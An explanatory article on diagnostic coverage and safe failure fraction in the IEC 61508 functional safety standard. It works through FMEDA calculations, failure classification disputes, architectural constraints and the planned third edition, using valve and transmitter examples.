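# Diagnostic coverage and safe failure fraction in functional safety standards, and whether AI could report an equivalent

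## Safe and dangerous failures in functional safety

Functional safety is the safety provided by automatic systems that detect hazardous situations and act on them, such as by closing a pipeline when the pressure gets too high or firing a car's airbag. Designers estimate how often these systems will fail and what the consequences will be. The consequences matter because a shutdown system that stops a plant for no reason mostly costs money, while one that has stopped working without anyone noticing is a hazard. Two figures express this second estimate. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that a system's own automatic checks catch. The safe failure fraction (SFF) is the share of all failures that either leave the safety function working or are caught by those checks.

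Diagnostic coverage and safe failure fraction both appear in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a chapter of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, traces the standard to a debate about using computers in safety systems. Before the 1980s, these systems used electromechanical relays for their logic. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that the new devices could be trusted with safety. Engineers knew how relays behaved, whereas a software fault could lie hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it, and a program was easier to alter than hard wiring. But programmable devices were much better at diagnosing and reporting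 their own faults. With IEC 61508, the industry tried to set out the conditions under which such technology was acceptable. The standard has seven parts, and the first four are mandatory for anyone who claims to comply. The second edition, from 2010, is still current, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date of a third.

Industries also derive their own standards from IEC 61508, such as IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) describes the ISO 26262 series as the adaptation of IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. The 2018 edition replaced the first edition, from 2011, and added requirements for trucks, buses and motorcycles. ISO 26262 also covers the outcomes of failures, but it uses its own metrics, which concern single-point and latent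 faults.

### A valve that must close

*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives an example of a shutdown loop from oil and gas plants. A transmitter measures the pressure in a tank and sends the reading to a controller. If the reading passes a set limit, the controller cuts the signal to a small solenoid valve, which switches over and lets a large shutdown valve close. A separate control system normally controls the pressure, so the shutdown loop is needed only when that system cannot keep the pressure within limits. Engineers call each such occasion a demand.

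A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a hazard arises. A safe state is a condition in which the hazard is absent or acceptably controlled. This loop's safety function is to close the valve at high pressure, which puts the tank in its safe state. Some equipment has to keep operating to stay safe. Lundteigen points out that a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water running, and an aircraft has to go on flying to the nearest suitable airport.

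Engineers distinguish between faults and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition in a part, such as corrosion on the valve's stem. A failure is the loss of a required function, and it happens at a point in time, in this case when the valve becomes unable to close. This can happen months before anyone needs the valve to close, with no visible change, because the valve was already open and stays open.

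A valve can fail by sticking open, closing too slowly, leaking when closed, or closing when it isn't needed. Sticking open is a dangerous failure because it stops the safety function from working when needed. A long enough delay or a large enough leak has the same effect. In IEC 61508, a safe failure is one that does not stop the safety function from working, and typically it triggers the function unnecessarily. Closing the valve when it isn't needed is a safe failure because the plant loses some production, but the pressure cannot build up.

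Whether a failure is safe or dangerous depends on how the device is used. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, notes that a valve's failure to close is dangerous if the safety action is to close the valve, and safe if the action is to open it. A manufacturer who publishes a split between safe and dangerous failures therefore has to state what use the split assumes.

A failure classified as "safe" can also lead to harm. Lundteigen and Rausand (2006) remark in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* that recovering from a safe failure can itself be hazardous. Stopping and restarting a large plant, for example, carries risks. In other cases, the failure itself can cause harm. An airbag's safety function is to inflate, so inflating without a crash counts as a safe failure under the definition, yet it can make a driver lose control of the car. The classification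 works well for the tank because a closed valve is acceptable at practically any time. Where no state is safe in every situation, the designers have to pick the one that suits the most critical situation, and some "safe" failures will then do harm.

Design can move failures from the dangerous class to the safe one. Many shutdown valves contain a spring that closes them when they lose the power holding them open. A power cut therefore closes the valve, whereas it would disable a valve that needed power to close. Engineers call this fail-safe design. It causes more needless shutdowns, and it does not protect against every fault, since a spring cannot close a valve whose stem has seized.

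### Diagnostics and proof tests

A dangerous failure does much less damage if someone learns of it quickly. If an electronic fault freezes the pressure transmitter's reading at a normal value, the controller cannot detect a rise in pressure. Many transmitters, however, check themselves for internal faults and force their output outside the valid range when they find one. The controller can recognise that value as a fault signal, and technicians can replace the transmitter within hours. IEC 61508 classes a failure caught this way as a dangerous detected failure, where "detected" means found by automatic diagnostics while the system is operating.

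The seized valve, by contrast, has little or no built-in diagnostics, and it normally stays in one position for months. Operators find out that it has seized either when a real demand arrives and the valve stays open, or when they carry out a proof test, a periodic check in which they make the safety function act and watch whether it does. Until then the failure is dangerous and undetected. "Undetected" means only that the diagnostics missed the failure, since a good proof test will eventually find it.

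Technicians can deal with a detected failure in hours, but an undetected one can persist for most of the interval between proof tests, which runs from months to a few years. Dangerous undetected failures therefore dominate calculations of a safety function's reliability.

### Random and systematic failures

The standards sort failures by cause as well as by effect. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation or disturbance, such as corrosion or fatigue. Nobody can predict when a given valve will seize, but engineers can estimate the failure rate from records of many valves. A systematic failure results from a flaw in design, software or procedure, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If the designer chose an actuator too weak to close the valve against full pressure, every copy of that valve will stick open at full pressure, even when new. Someone has to change the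 design, because an identical replacement would fail in the same way.

IEC 61508 counts all software failures as systematic. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time, but the arrival of that input may well be a random process. If so, the failures are also a random process, and one can estimate their frequency. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* rejects the inference, which some readers draw from the standard, that statistics have no place in the study of software.

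In the standards, diagnostic coverage and SFF count only random hardware failures. Lundteigen expects systematic faults to contribute most to the failures that plants experience in operation, since manufacturers build safety devices to very low rates of random failure and leave systematic faults out of their published figures because they cannot foresee how customers will install and use the product. Lundteigen and Rausand cite a Norwegian reliability handbook that likewise attributes only a limited fraction of actual failures to random hardware failures. The two kinds are also harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. Maintenance crews often repair a device without finding the underlying cause, so the failure returns at irregular times and looks much like a random one in the failure statistics. An SFF of 95% for the valve loop therefore describes failures from wear and breakage and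 does not cover a pressure limit that the programmer entered incorrectly.

### How often a safety function fails

The basic quantity is the failure rate (λ), the expected number of failures per unit of time. Because good components rarely fail, manufacturers often state it in FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. In a worked example, Lundteigen gives a shutdown valve a dangerous undetected failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 3,000 FIT, or one such failure in about 38 years. Analysts usually treat the rate as constant, which is fairly accurate for the middle of a device's life, after early manufacturing defects have shown up and before wear sets in.

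A plant's owner most wants to know whether the valve will close when the pressure rises, which a failure rate alone does not show. For safety functions that face a demand once a year or less, IEC 61508 uses the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). If a proof test is thorough and the crew repairs every fault they find, a single device works just after the test. The probability that it has failed unnoticed after a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when λt is small. This probability rises until the next test and then drops back to zero, so its graph is a sawtooth. Its average over a test interval of length τ is about λτ/2, because a failure occurs on average halfway between two tests and leaves the valve useless until the second.

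With yearly tests (every 8,760 hours), Lundteigen's valve has a PFD of about 0.013. The same example gives a pressure transmitter a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a controller 10⁻⁷, for PFDs of roughly 0.0044 and 0.0004. A loop with one of each needs all three to work, and because the probabilities are small, they can be added to give a PFD of about 0.018. The loop would therefore fail to respond to about one demand in 56. The valve, the mechanical part with the least self-diagnosis, contributes most of this. Testing all three twice a year would halve the loop's PFD to about 0.009 without changing any component.

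When demands come more than once a year, or the function works continuously, as in railway signalling, a demand is likely to occur before a proof test finds a dangerous failure. The measure is then the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, abbreviated PFH because the term used to begin with "probability".

IEC 61508 divides both measures into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SIL). A risk analysis determines which level a safety function needs.

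| Level | PFD, low demand | PFH, high or continuous demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, translate SIL 2 as less than one failure in 100 demands or, at high demand, less than one in about 100 years. The valve loop falls in the SIL 1 band with yearly tests and just reaches the SIL 2 band with half-yearly tests. ISO 26262 has a corresponding scale of automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A, the least stringent, to D.

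A safety function must reach the band for its SIL, but that is not sufficient. PFD and PFH leave out mistakes in specifications and programs, and they are calculated from uncertain data. Each SIL therefore also has requirements for hardware architecture, software development and working procedures, which become stricter at higher levels.

### How a failure ends

PFD and PFH measure how often a safety function fails to protect its users, while SFF describes the outcome of failures once they occur. Lundteigen interprets SFF as a conditional probability. Given that a safe or dangerous failure has occurred, SFF is the probability that it leads to the safe state or that diagnostics find it in time for a quick repair. Diagnostic coverage has the same form but applies only to dangerous failures. In practice, analysts compute both as ratios of failure rates. These ratios match the conditional probabilities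 when rates are constant, because the chance that the next failure is of a certain kind then equals the rate of that kind divided by the total rate.

A valve assembly can have a lower SFF than another and still suffer fewer dangerous undetected failures, as two invented examples show. Assembly A has a total failure rate of 1,000 FIT, of which 600 are safe, 300 dangerous detected and 100 dangerous undetected, so its SFF is 90%. Assembly B has a total of only 100 FIT, split into 40, 10 and 50 in the same order. Its SFF is 50%, meaning that half its failures are dangerous and undetected. Yet B suffers such failures half as often as A, and with the same test interval its PFD is half as large. An owner who cares only about the valve closing on demand should therefore prefer B.

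SFF can still be useful. Failure rates are hard to know, and someone who doubts that B's total is as low as 100 FIT has a reason to care about what happens when B fails. But SFF is a proportion of failures, not a rate per hour or per demand, so even the highest SFF doesn't limit how many failures there will be.

The conditional reading also depends on people responding to detected failures. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that the calculation counts dangerous detected failures as favourable only because it assumes immediate follow-up and repair, with other measures to maintain safety in the meantime. If the transmitter raises its alarm and operators ignore it for a month, the tank has no working protection for that month, but the SFF on the certificate does not change.

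## How IEC 61508 calculates diagnostic coverage and safe failure fraction

Manufacturers get both figures from a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). An analyst lists the device's parts in a table and records how often each one fails, in what ways, how each kind of failure affects the safety function, and what share of those failures the diagnostics would detect. The analyst can fill in the table from a circuit diagram and published failure rates before anyone has built the device.

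### Filling in the table

The table below is an FMEDA of an invented pressure transmitter for the shutdown loop described earlier, in which a controller closes a valve when the pressure reading passes a limit. The transmitter has only three parts, to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. A real FMEDA has rows for the failure modes of each resistor, capacitor and chip.

| Part | Failure mode | Rate (FIT) | Effect | Coverage | Detected (FIT) | Undetected (FIT) |
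|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | Reads too high | 160 | Safe | – | – | – |
| Pressure sensor | Reads too low or freezes | 240 | Dangerous | 90% | 216 | 24 |
| Processor and memory | Half of all failures | 200 | Safe | – | – | – |
| Processor and memory | Other half | 200 | Dangerous | 99% | 198 | 2 |
| Output stage | Signal too high | 140 | Safe | – | – | – |
| Output stage | Signal too low or stuck | 60 | Dangerous | 60% | 36 | 24 |

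The analyst starts from the parts list and gives each part a failure rate, using the manufacturer's reliability data or a handbook. For a chip, the analyst mainly needs to know roughly how many transistors it has. *50% Safe*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, reproduces an extract from the handbook SN 29500. In that extract, moving from the band for up to 500,000 transistors to the band for up to 5 million might raise the rate from 60 FIT to 70.

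Next, the analyst divides each part's failure rate among its failure modes. The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *Assessing Safe Failure Fraction and Diagnostic Coverage* sets out this step in columns for the part's total rate, the failure mode of interest, that mode's percentage of the total, and the hazardous failure rate. In the invented example, the sensor has a total rate of 400 FIT, and 60% of its failures make it read too low or freeze, so those failure modes account for 240 FIT.

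The analyst then judges how each failure mode affects the safety function. A reading that is too high makes the controller close the valve needlessly, which is a safe failure. A reading that is too low, or stuck at a normal value, hides a rise in pressure, which is a dangerous failure. This judgement depends on how the device is used, so Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* concludes that nobody can do an FMEDA of a chip without assuming a use for it.

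Finally, the analyst assigns each dangerous row the percentage of failures that the diagnostics detect. If the transmitter's self-checks detect 90% of the failures that make the sensor read low or freeze, 216 of the 240 FIT are dangerous detected and 24 are dangerous undetected.

### Adding up

Write λS for the total rate of safe failures, λDD for dangerous detected failures and λDU for dangerous undetected ones. The two figures are then

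DC = λDD / (λDD + λDU)

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

The transmitter has a total failure rate of 1,000 FIT, of which 500 are safe, 450 dangerous detected and 50 dangerous undetected. Its diagnostic coverage is 450/500, or 90%, and its SFF is 950/1,000, or 95%. The 50 dangerous undetected FIT amount to one such failure in about 2,300 years of operation. With yearly proof tests, they give a probability of failure on demand of about 0.0002.

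Some analyses also split safe failures into detected and undetected ones. This doesn't change SFF, because SFF counts every safe failure as favourable. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, note that users of the standard disagree about what a detected safe failure is, and themselves take it to be a fault that the self-test catches before it can trip the component.

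Both figures are averages weighted by failure rate. The three coverage values in the table have an unweighted average of 83%, but overall coverage is 90% because most dangerous failures occur in the sensor and the processor. The output stage accounts for only 60 of the 500 dangerous FIT, yet its undetected dangerous failure rate is the same as the sensor's. Raising the output stage's coverage from 60% to 90% would cut the transmitter's undetected total from 50 FIT to 32 and raise the SFF to 96.8%.

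The weighting also allows a well-monitored part to make up for a badly monitored one. Analog Devices' *Understanding Safe Failure Fraction* gives the example of a 400 FIT temperature probe connected to a 66 FIT converter chip. The probe mostly fails by going open-circuit, which the chip can detect by passing a small current through it. If the chip detects 99% of the probe's failures, that covers 396 of the pair's 466 FIT. The pair's SFF is then about 85%, even if every failure of the chip itself is dangerous and undetected. The post describes this as bad practice, although it complies with the standard, and mentions proposals to address "balanced architectures" in the third edition.

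DC and SFF are ratios of failure rates, so they do not change if every rate in an FMEDA is too low by the same factor. An analyst can therefore get SFF right while misjudging how often the device fails. SFF depends on the split between safe and dangerous failures and on the coverage values, and analysts often rely on assumptions for both.

### The half-and-half assumption

A processor can fail in too many ways for analysts to list, unlike a resistor, whose failures fall into a few modes. For complex components, IEC 61508 therefore lets analysts assume that half of the failures are safe and half are dangerous, as the table above does for the processor. According to Analog Devices, this text has not changed since 1998. The assumption is most useful to companies that build safety systems from standard chips, because these chips usually come with a datasheet and a predicted failure rate but no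 FMEDA.

If the analyst applies the assumption to a whole device, the formula for SFF reduces to 50% + DC/2. A device with no diagnostics then has an SFF of 50%, because the analyst counts half of its failures as safe without examining the circuit. With 90% coverage, the SFF is 95%.

More generally, if a fraction d of failures is dangerous, SFF = 1 − d × (1 − DC). The table shows how strongly SFF depends on d.

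| Diagnostic coverage | SFF if 25% of failures are dangerous | SFF if 50% are | SFF if 75% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 97.5% | 95% | 92.5% |
| 99% | 99.75% | 99.5% | 99.25% |

If diagnostics detect nearly all dangerous failures, the SFF is high whatever the split between safe and dangerous failures, so a wrong guess about the split hardly changes it. Without diagnostics, the SFF equals the assumed share of safe failures.

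A worked example in Part 6 of the standard applies the assumption more selectively, to a chip whose failure rate Analog Devices reconstructs as 744 FIT. Open and short circuits make up 30% of the failures, and all count as dangerous. The other 70% are drift and functional failures, which the example divides equally between safe and dangerous. That makes 65% of the chip's failures dangerous. With 90% coverage, about 48 FIT of dangerous failures remain undetected, and the SFF is 93.5%.

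The example does not give the source of the 30% and 70%. The post's author suggests a 1991 collection of failure data, in which open and short circuits account for 30.9% of the failures of simple digital chips. When analysts have no such data, they commonly divide a chip's failure rate equally among its failure modes. With the four modes here, that would make 75% of the failures dangerous and give an SFF of 92.5%. Some engineers defend such rough divisions because they value an FMEDA more for making people think through the failures than for the number it produces. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it gives a buyer little reason to trust an SFF stated to a decimal place on a certificate.

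### Where coverage values come from

An analyst can take coverage values from the standard's tables, estimate them, or measure them. Part 2 of IEC 61508 has tables of diagnostic techniques for different kinds of hardware. They cap the coverage a designer can claim for each technique at low (60%), medium (90%) or high (99%). The draft third edition from IEC (2025) keeps separate tables for processing units, memory, data paths, power supplies, clocks, sensors and actuators, among others.

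Among techniques for checking a processor's working memory, a parity bit has a low rating. It is an extra bit stored with each word of data and set so that the total number of ones is, say, always even. If a fault flips one bit, the total becomes odd and the hardware detects the error, but if it flips two, the total stays even and the error goes undetected. Storing all the data in two separate memories and comparing them has a high rating, because both copies are unlikely to go wrong in the same way at once.

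Moving up a coverage rating reduces dangerous undetected failures by more than the change in SFF suggests. For a device with 500 safe and 500 dangerous FIT, low (60%), medium (90%) and high (99%) coverage leave 200, 50 and 5 dangerous FIT undetected. Going from medium to high raises the SFF by only 4.5 percentage points, from 95% to 99.5%, but cuts the rate of dangerous undetected failures to a tenth. Each rating is also a generic maximum for a technique, so a poorly implemented memory test can detect a much smaller share of failures than its rating.

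Many diagnostics do not match an entry in the tables, or overlap with one another, so the analyst has to estimate their coverage. For example, an ordinary watchdog is a timer that raises an alarm if the processor stops sending it regular signals, so it can miss a processor that still sends the signals but calculates wrongly. Some watchdogs, as Analog Devices explains, also give the processor small sums and check the answers, which catches some of those failures. How many it catches depends on how processors fail in practice, which a circuit diagram does not show. Engineers can instead measure coverage by fault injection, deliberately introducing faults and counting how many the diagnostics catch.

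Methods also differ in what they count as detection. IEC 61508 counts only failures found by automatic diagnostics. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues' handbook for PDS, a method widely used in the Norwegian oil industry, also counts failures that staff happen to notice between proof tests, such as when a control-room operator sees that a reading has frozen. The same valve or transmitter can therefore have higher coverage under PDS than under IEC 61508, though the difference is smaller on an unmanned platform, where there are fewer people to notice failures.

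A diagnostic counts only if it works fast enough to prevent a hazard. Suppose a device checks its memory every 15 minutes and its measuring circuit every second, and takes one second to reach the safe state. If a failure takes 20 minutes to lead to a hazard, both checks count. If it takes one minute, only the measuring circuit check counts, because the memory check could come 14 minutes too late. A diagnostic must also be accurate enough. If a manufacturer promises accuracy to within 1%, a check that can only confirm a reading to within 2% does not count.

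The same chip can therefore have different coverage and SFF in different products. Analog Devices gives the example of a converter with a claimed SFF of 85%. A customer who runs two in parallel and compares their outputs could easily get above 95%. The chip maker's figure is best read as an estimate for the use the maker had in mind.

### Failures that no longer count

Until 2010, a manufacturer could raise a device's SFF by adding parts that had nothing to do with safety. The first edition of IEC 61508 defined a safe failure as one without the potential to put the safety system in a "hazardous or fail-to-function state". Hauge and colleagues observe that this definition could include failures with no effect on any of the system's functions.

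Suppose the transmitter also has a display that shows the pressure to staff and fails at a rate of 1,000 FIT. The display plays no role in closing the valve, so under the first edition all its failures could count as safe. The SFF would rise from 95% to (500 + 1,000 + 450)/2,000, or 97.5%, while the rate of dangerous undetected failures stayed at 50 FIT. A display that failed more often would raise the SFF further.

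The 2010 edition stopped this by introducing two categories. A "no part" failure occurs in a component that plays no part in the safety function, such as the display. A "no effect" failure occurs in a component that does play a part, but the failure has no direct effect on the function. An example is a minor leak of hydraulic oil from the mechanism that moves a valve. When calculating SFF, analysts exclude these failures from both the safe failures and the total. Analog Devices explains that a failure now counts as safe only if it triggers the safety function needlessly or makes that more likely.

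If 200 of the transmitter's 500 safe FIT turn out to have no effect, its SFF falls to (300 + 450)/(300 + 450 + 50), or 93.75%, even though the transmitter is just as dangerous as before. The change is small because the diagnostics detect most of the dangerous failures. Without diagnostics, the SFF would fall from 50% to 37.5%.

PDS excluded such failures even before the second edition came out. Hauge and colleagues divide failures into dangerous ones, safe ones that could cause a needless shutdown, and non-critical ones, and leave the last group out of SFF. They expected the revised standard to exclude non-critical failures too, since the committee draft already proposed it.

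Some documents still use the older method. A Pepperl+Fuchs failure analysis for a device that detects when a machine has stopped moving counts "don't care" failures as safe. It adds that these failures do not affect safety or reliability and users should leave them out when estimating needless shutdowns. Electropedia's *safe failure fraction* entry also defines SFF as a fraction of the "overall random hardware failure rate", which, read literally, would include failures with no effect. A buyer comparing two SFFs therefore needs to know which edition each manufacturer followed.

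The exclusion has also led some experts to object to the half-and-half assumption, because it ignores failures without effect. Analog Devices replies that leaving them in the total is the cautious choice. Take a chip with a failure rate of 100 FIT and no diagnostics. If the analyst divides the total in half, the SFF is 50% and the dangerous undetected rate is 50 FIT. If the analyst first removes 50 FIT as having no effect and then halves the rest, the SFF is still 50%, but the dangerous undetected rate is only 25 FIT. (Under the first edition, the second calculation would have given an SFF of 75%.) The example supports Analog Devices' argument, but it assumes that the remaining failures divide equally between safe and dangerous. In the standard's example, 65% of the chip's failures are dangerous, and for such a chip the half-and-half assumption gives too high an SFF.

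### Disputes over classification

The new categories removed an easy way to inflate SFF, but they also gave analysts more to disagree about. The certification company exida complained in a position paper, *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance* (2010), that the definitions lacked clarity, and it proposed its own. About a decade later, Analog Devices listed several cases that still had no settled answer.

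One of them concerns a toxic gas detector with a specified accuracy of 2%. A stuck bit makes it read 1% too low. This makes an alarm slightly less likely when there is gas, so the failure is dangerous under the 2010 definition. But the reading is still within the specified accuracy, so an analyst could also say that the failure has no effect. The failure cannot be classed as safe, because it does not make a needless alarm more likely.

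In another case, a chip fails dangerously if its ground connection breaks, so the designer adds a second ground pin. The chip now fails this way only if both pins break. But losing either pin makes the chip slightly less likely to work when needed, so on a literal reading each loss counts as a dangerous failure. Such breaks are also very hard to detect, so they count as undetected. The SFF therefore falls even though the chip is safer. An analyst can avoid this result by classing the loss of one pin as having no effect.

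Failure of the diagnostics themselves may be the case with the largest consequences. If the transmitter's self-checking circuit breaks, the transmitter still measures correctly, but its next dangerous failure will go undetected. Suppose this circuit adds 100 FIT to the transmitter's 1,000 and nothing checks the circuit. The SFF is 950/1,100, or about 86%, if an analyst treats the circuit's failures as dangerous and undetected, and 95% if the analyst treats them as having no effect. Analog Devices favours the second reading for SFF, but notes that these failures can still raise the probability that the safety function fails on demand. exida put them in a separate category called annunciation failures.

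### The third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Voting closed on 13 November 2026 for Part 2, which contains the rules for DC and SFF, and for Part 7 (IEC, 2026). IEC lists the edition as still in development, and the 61508 Association's forecast of early 2027 still looks plausible.

The calculation method seems likely to stay. The 2025 draft of Part 2 keeps the annex on diagnostic coverage and SFF, and the draft of Part 6 from IEC (2025) keeps a worked example. When the engineer at Analog Devices looked into the half-and-half assumption, no national committee had asked to remove it.

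The larger changes concern the diagnostics. Part 2 gains a clause of requirements for diagnostic functions, and the draft of Part 4, also from IEC (2025), adds definitions for them. A new annex to Part 6 gives three ways to include failures of the diagnostics when calculating PFD and PFH. Analysts could then account for the broken self-checking circuit, at least when they work out how often the safety function will fail. Another new annex explains how to estimate failure rates, with confidence intervals, from field experience, and includes separate methods for detected and undetected failures.

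## The safety level a given safe failure fraction permits, and objections to the rule

In IEC 61508, SFF helps determine how many copies of a device a designer must install. Hardware for a given SIL has to pass two checks. The PFD or PFH of the whole safety function must fall in the right band, and each subsystem (in the shutdown loop, the sensors, the controller and the valves) must have enough redundancy. The standard calls these redundancy requirements architectural constraints and offers two ways to work them out, of which only Route 1H uses SFF.

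### Type A, type B and the table

Hardware fault tolerance (HFT) is the number of dangerous faults a subsystem can have without losing its safety function. A single pressure sensor has an HFT of 0. Two sensors, either of which can trigger the shutdown, have an HFT of 1. This arrangement is called 1oo2, for "one out of two". If k out of n devices must work, the HFT is n − k, so a 2oo3 arrangement also has an HFT of 1.

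The standard also sorts devices by how well engineers understand them. A device is type A if its failure modes are well defined, engineers can fully determine how it behaves when faulty, and there are enough dependable failure data to support the claimed rates of dangerous failure. Any other device is type B. As a rule of thumb, Lundteigen puts valves and switches in type A, and controllers in type B because nobody can list every way in which a processor and its software might fail. Smart sensors are usually type B, though a simple sensor with an analogue output and a long record of use may qualify as type A.

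The table gives the highest SIL that a subsystem of identical devices can claim.

| SFF | Type A, HFT 0 | Type A, HFT 1 | Type A, HFT 2 | Type B, HFT 0 | Type B, HFT 1 | Type B, HFT 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
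| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

*Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), gives the example of a type B smart sensor with an SFF of 85%. Alone, the sensor can claim only SIL 1. If the safety function needs SIL 2, the designer has to raise the HFT to 1 by using two sensors in a 1oo2 arrangement or three in 2oo3. The same sensor is then placed in a loop with a type B controller (SFF 95%) and a type A valve (SFF 62%). Both of these can serve alone at SIL 2, so only the sensor needs redundancy. The valve can claim a higher SIL than the sensor, despite its much lower SFF, because it is simpler.

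Disputes about how to classify failures affect a plant's costs, because the table can require more equipment when the SFF is lower. The hypothetical transmitter from the FMEDA above contains a processor and is therefore type B. With an SFF of 95%, it can serve alone at SIL 2. If the analyst counts failures of its self-checking circuit as dangerous and undetected, its SFF drops to 86%, and the plant has to buy a second transmitter to reach SIL 2.

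To reach SIL 3, a plant needs three type A valves in series if their SFF is below 60%, but only two if it is 60% or more. According to the trade magazine PTQ (2024), designers and manufacturers have therefore always tried to show that a valve reaches 60%. A shutdown valve has little self-diagnosis, so its SFF is close to its share of safe failures. Reclassifying a few dangerous failures as safe can therefore save a customer from buying an expensive third valve.

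Partial stroke testing, which moves a valve a short distance to show that it hasn't seized, can also get the valve over the threshold. If the test counts as a diagnostic, the dangerous failures it finds are classed as detected and SFF rises, but SFF doesn't change if it counts as a proof test. Lundteigen and Rausand complained in 2006 that the standards did not make clear which it was, and asked whether running the test every week or every two months should make a difference.

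### Why a low calculated PFD does not lift the limit

Suppose the sensor with an SFF of 85% has a total failure rate of 200 FIT. Its dangerous undetected rate is then 30 FIT, and with yearly proof tests its PFD is about 0.00013, which is in the SIL 3 band. But the table allows only SIL 1 for the sensor on its own. Lundteigen and Rausand describe this as a weakest-link principle, in which the SIL is the lower of the results from the calculation and the table.

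The constraints reflect distrust of the calculation. Lundteigen calls them "brake pads" because a designer who starts from optimistic failure rates gets a PFD that is too low, and may build a system so simple that it needs modification later. Lundteigen and Rausand note that the calculation omits software faults and relies on uncertain failure data, and that an analyst may have misunderstood a failure mode and left it out. exida's *Back to Basics 15 Architectural Constraints* similarly defends the constraints because they stop people from claiming that a single set of equipment has reduced risk by seven orders of magnitude.

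Evidence supports this distrust. Hauge and colleagues report that manufacturers' predicted failure rates are often a tenth or less of those seen in operation. They attribute the gap to misclassified failures, overestimated diagnostic coverage and the omission of systematic failures. But the engineer at Analog Devices believes that handbooks such as SN 29500 are conservative on average (*I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF*). Both could be right, because handbooks predict how often electronic parts break, while plant records also include failures from blocked sensing lines and poor installation. A plant's owner has to deal with all of these failures, so some allowance for optimistic predictions seems justified.

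It is less clear that SFF is the right allowance. Misclassified failures and overestimated coverage distort both SFF and PFD, so the check is subject to some of the errors it is meant to guard against. Errors that scale every failure rate equally leave SFF unchanged, because it is a ratio. The size of the allowance is also hard to explain. If the true failure rates of the 200 FIT sensor were ten times higher, its PFD would be about 0.0013, which is still in the SIL 2 band, yet the table allows it only SIL 1.

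### Route 2H: field data instead of SFF

The 2010 edition added an alternative. As O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508* summarises it, Route 2H lets the SFF requirements lapse if the subsystem has a minimum amount of redundancy and there are adequate failure data from users. Analog Devices traces it to a debate about SFF within the IEC 61508 committee around 2008. The minimum HFT depends only on the SIL and on how often demands arrive:

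| Required SIL | Minimum HFT under Route 2H |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0 |
| SIL 2, low demand | 0 |
| SIL 2, high demand | 1 |
| SIL 3 | 1 |
| SIL 4 | 2 |

For SIL 2, the pressure sensor with an SFF of 85% needs a second, redundant sensor under Route 1H. One sensor is enough under Route 2H, because demands on the shutdown loop occur less than once a year.

In exchange, the manufacturer must supply a long operating history. The standard sets no minimum, but Lundteigen cites a suggestion from exida of 30 million hours across at least ten applications. A manufacturer with 1,000 units in service would need 3.4 years to reach that total, and would depend on customers to record failures properly. A change to the hardware or software can invalidate the data. Analog Devices adds that the route is unsuitable for new electronic modules, which have no history, and that its redundancy requirements are awkward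 for products such as robots, where space and weight are limited.

Route 2H also deals with optimism more directly, by requiring the analyst to include the uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose users report three dangerous undetected failures in 30 million hours. The best estimate is 100 FIT, but with so few failures the true rate could be higher. Assuming a constant rate, the analyst can be 90% confident that it is no higher than about 223 FIT. With yearly tests, using this figure raises the PFD from about 0.0004 to just under 0.001. Less data would raise it further. The analyst may then find that the device needs redundancy after all, or more frequent testing. Lundteigen expects the PFD under Route 2H to be higher in most cases, which offsets some of the saving.

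### Raising SFF with needless trips

Safe failures raise the SFF, so a device can qualify for a higher SIL by failing more often. A type B device with 100 FIT of safe failures, 300 dangerous detected and 100 dangerous undetected has an SFF of 400/500, or 80%, and used alone it can qualify for SIL 1. If the manufacturer fits a cheaper power supply whose breakdowns close the valve and add 500 FIT of safe failures, the SFF rises to 900/1,000, or 90%. The device can then qualify for SIL 2, although its dangerous undetected rate is still 100 FIT.

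The 2010 edition partly prevents this by excluding failures that have no effect on the safety function, but failures of this power supply close the valve, so they still count. Customers' dislike of needless shutdowns is another check, but a weak one at these rates. An extra 500 FIT adds one needless trip per device about every 228 years, which a buyer might well accept to avoid installing a second device.

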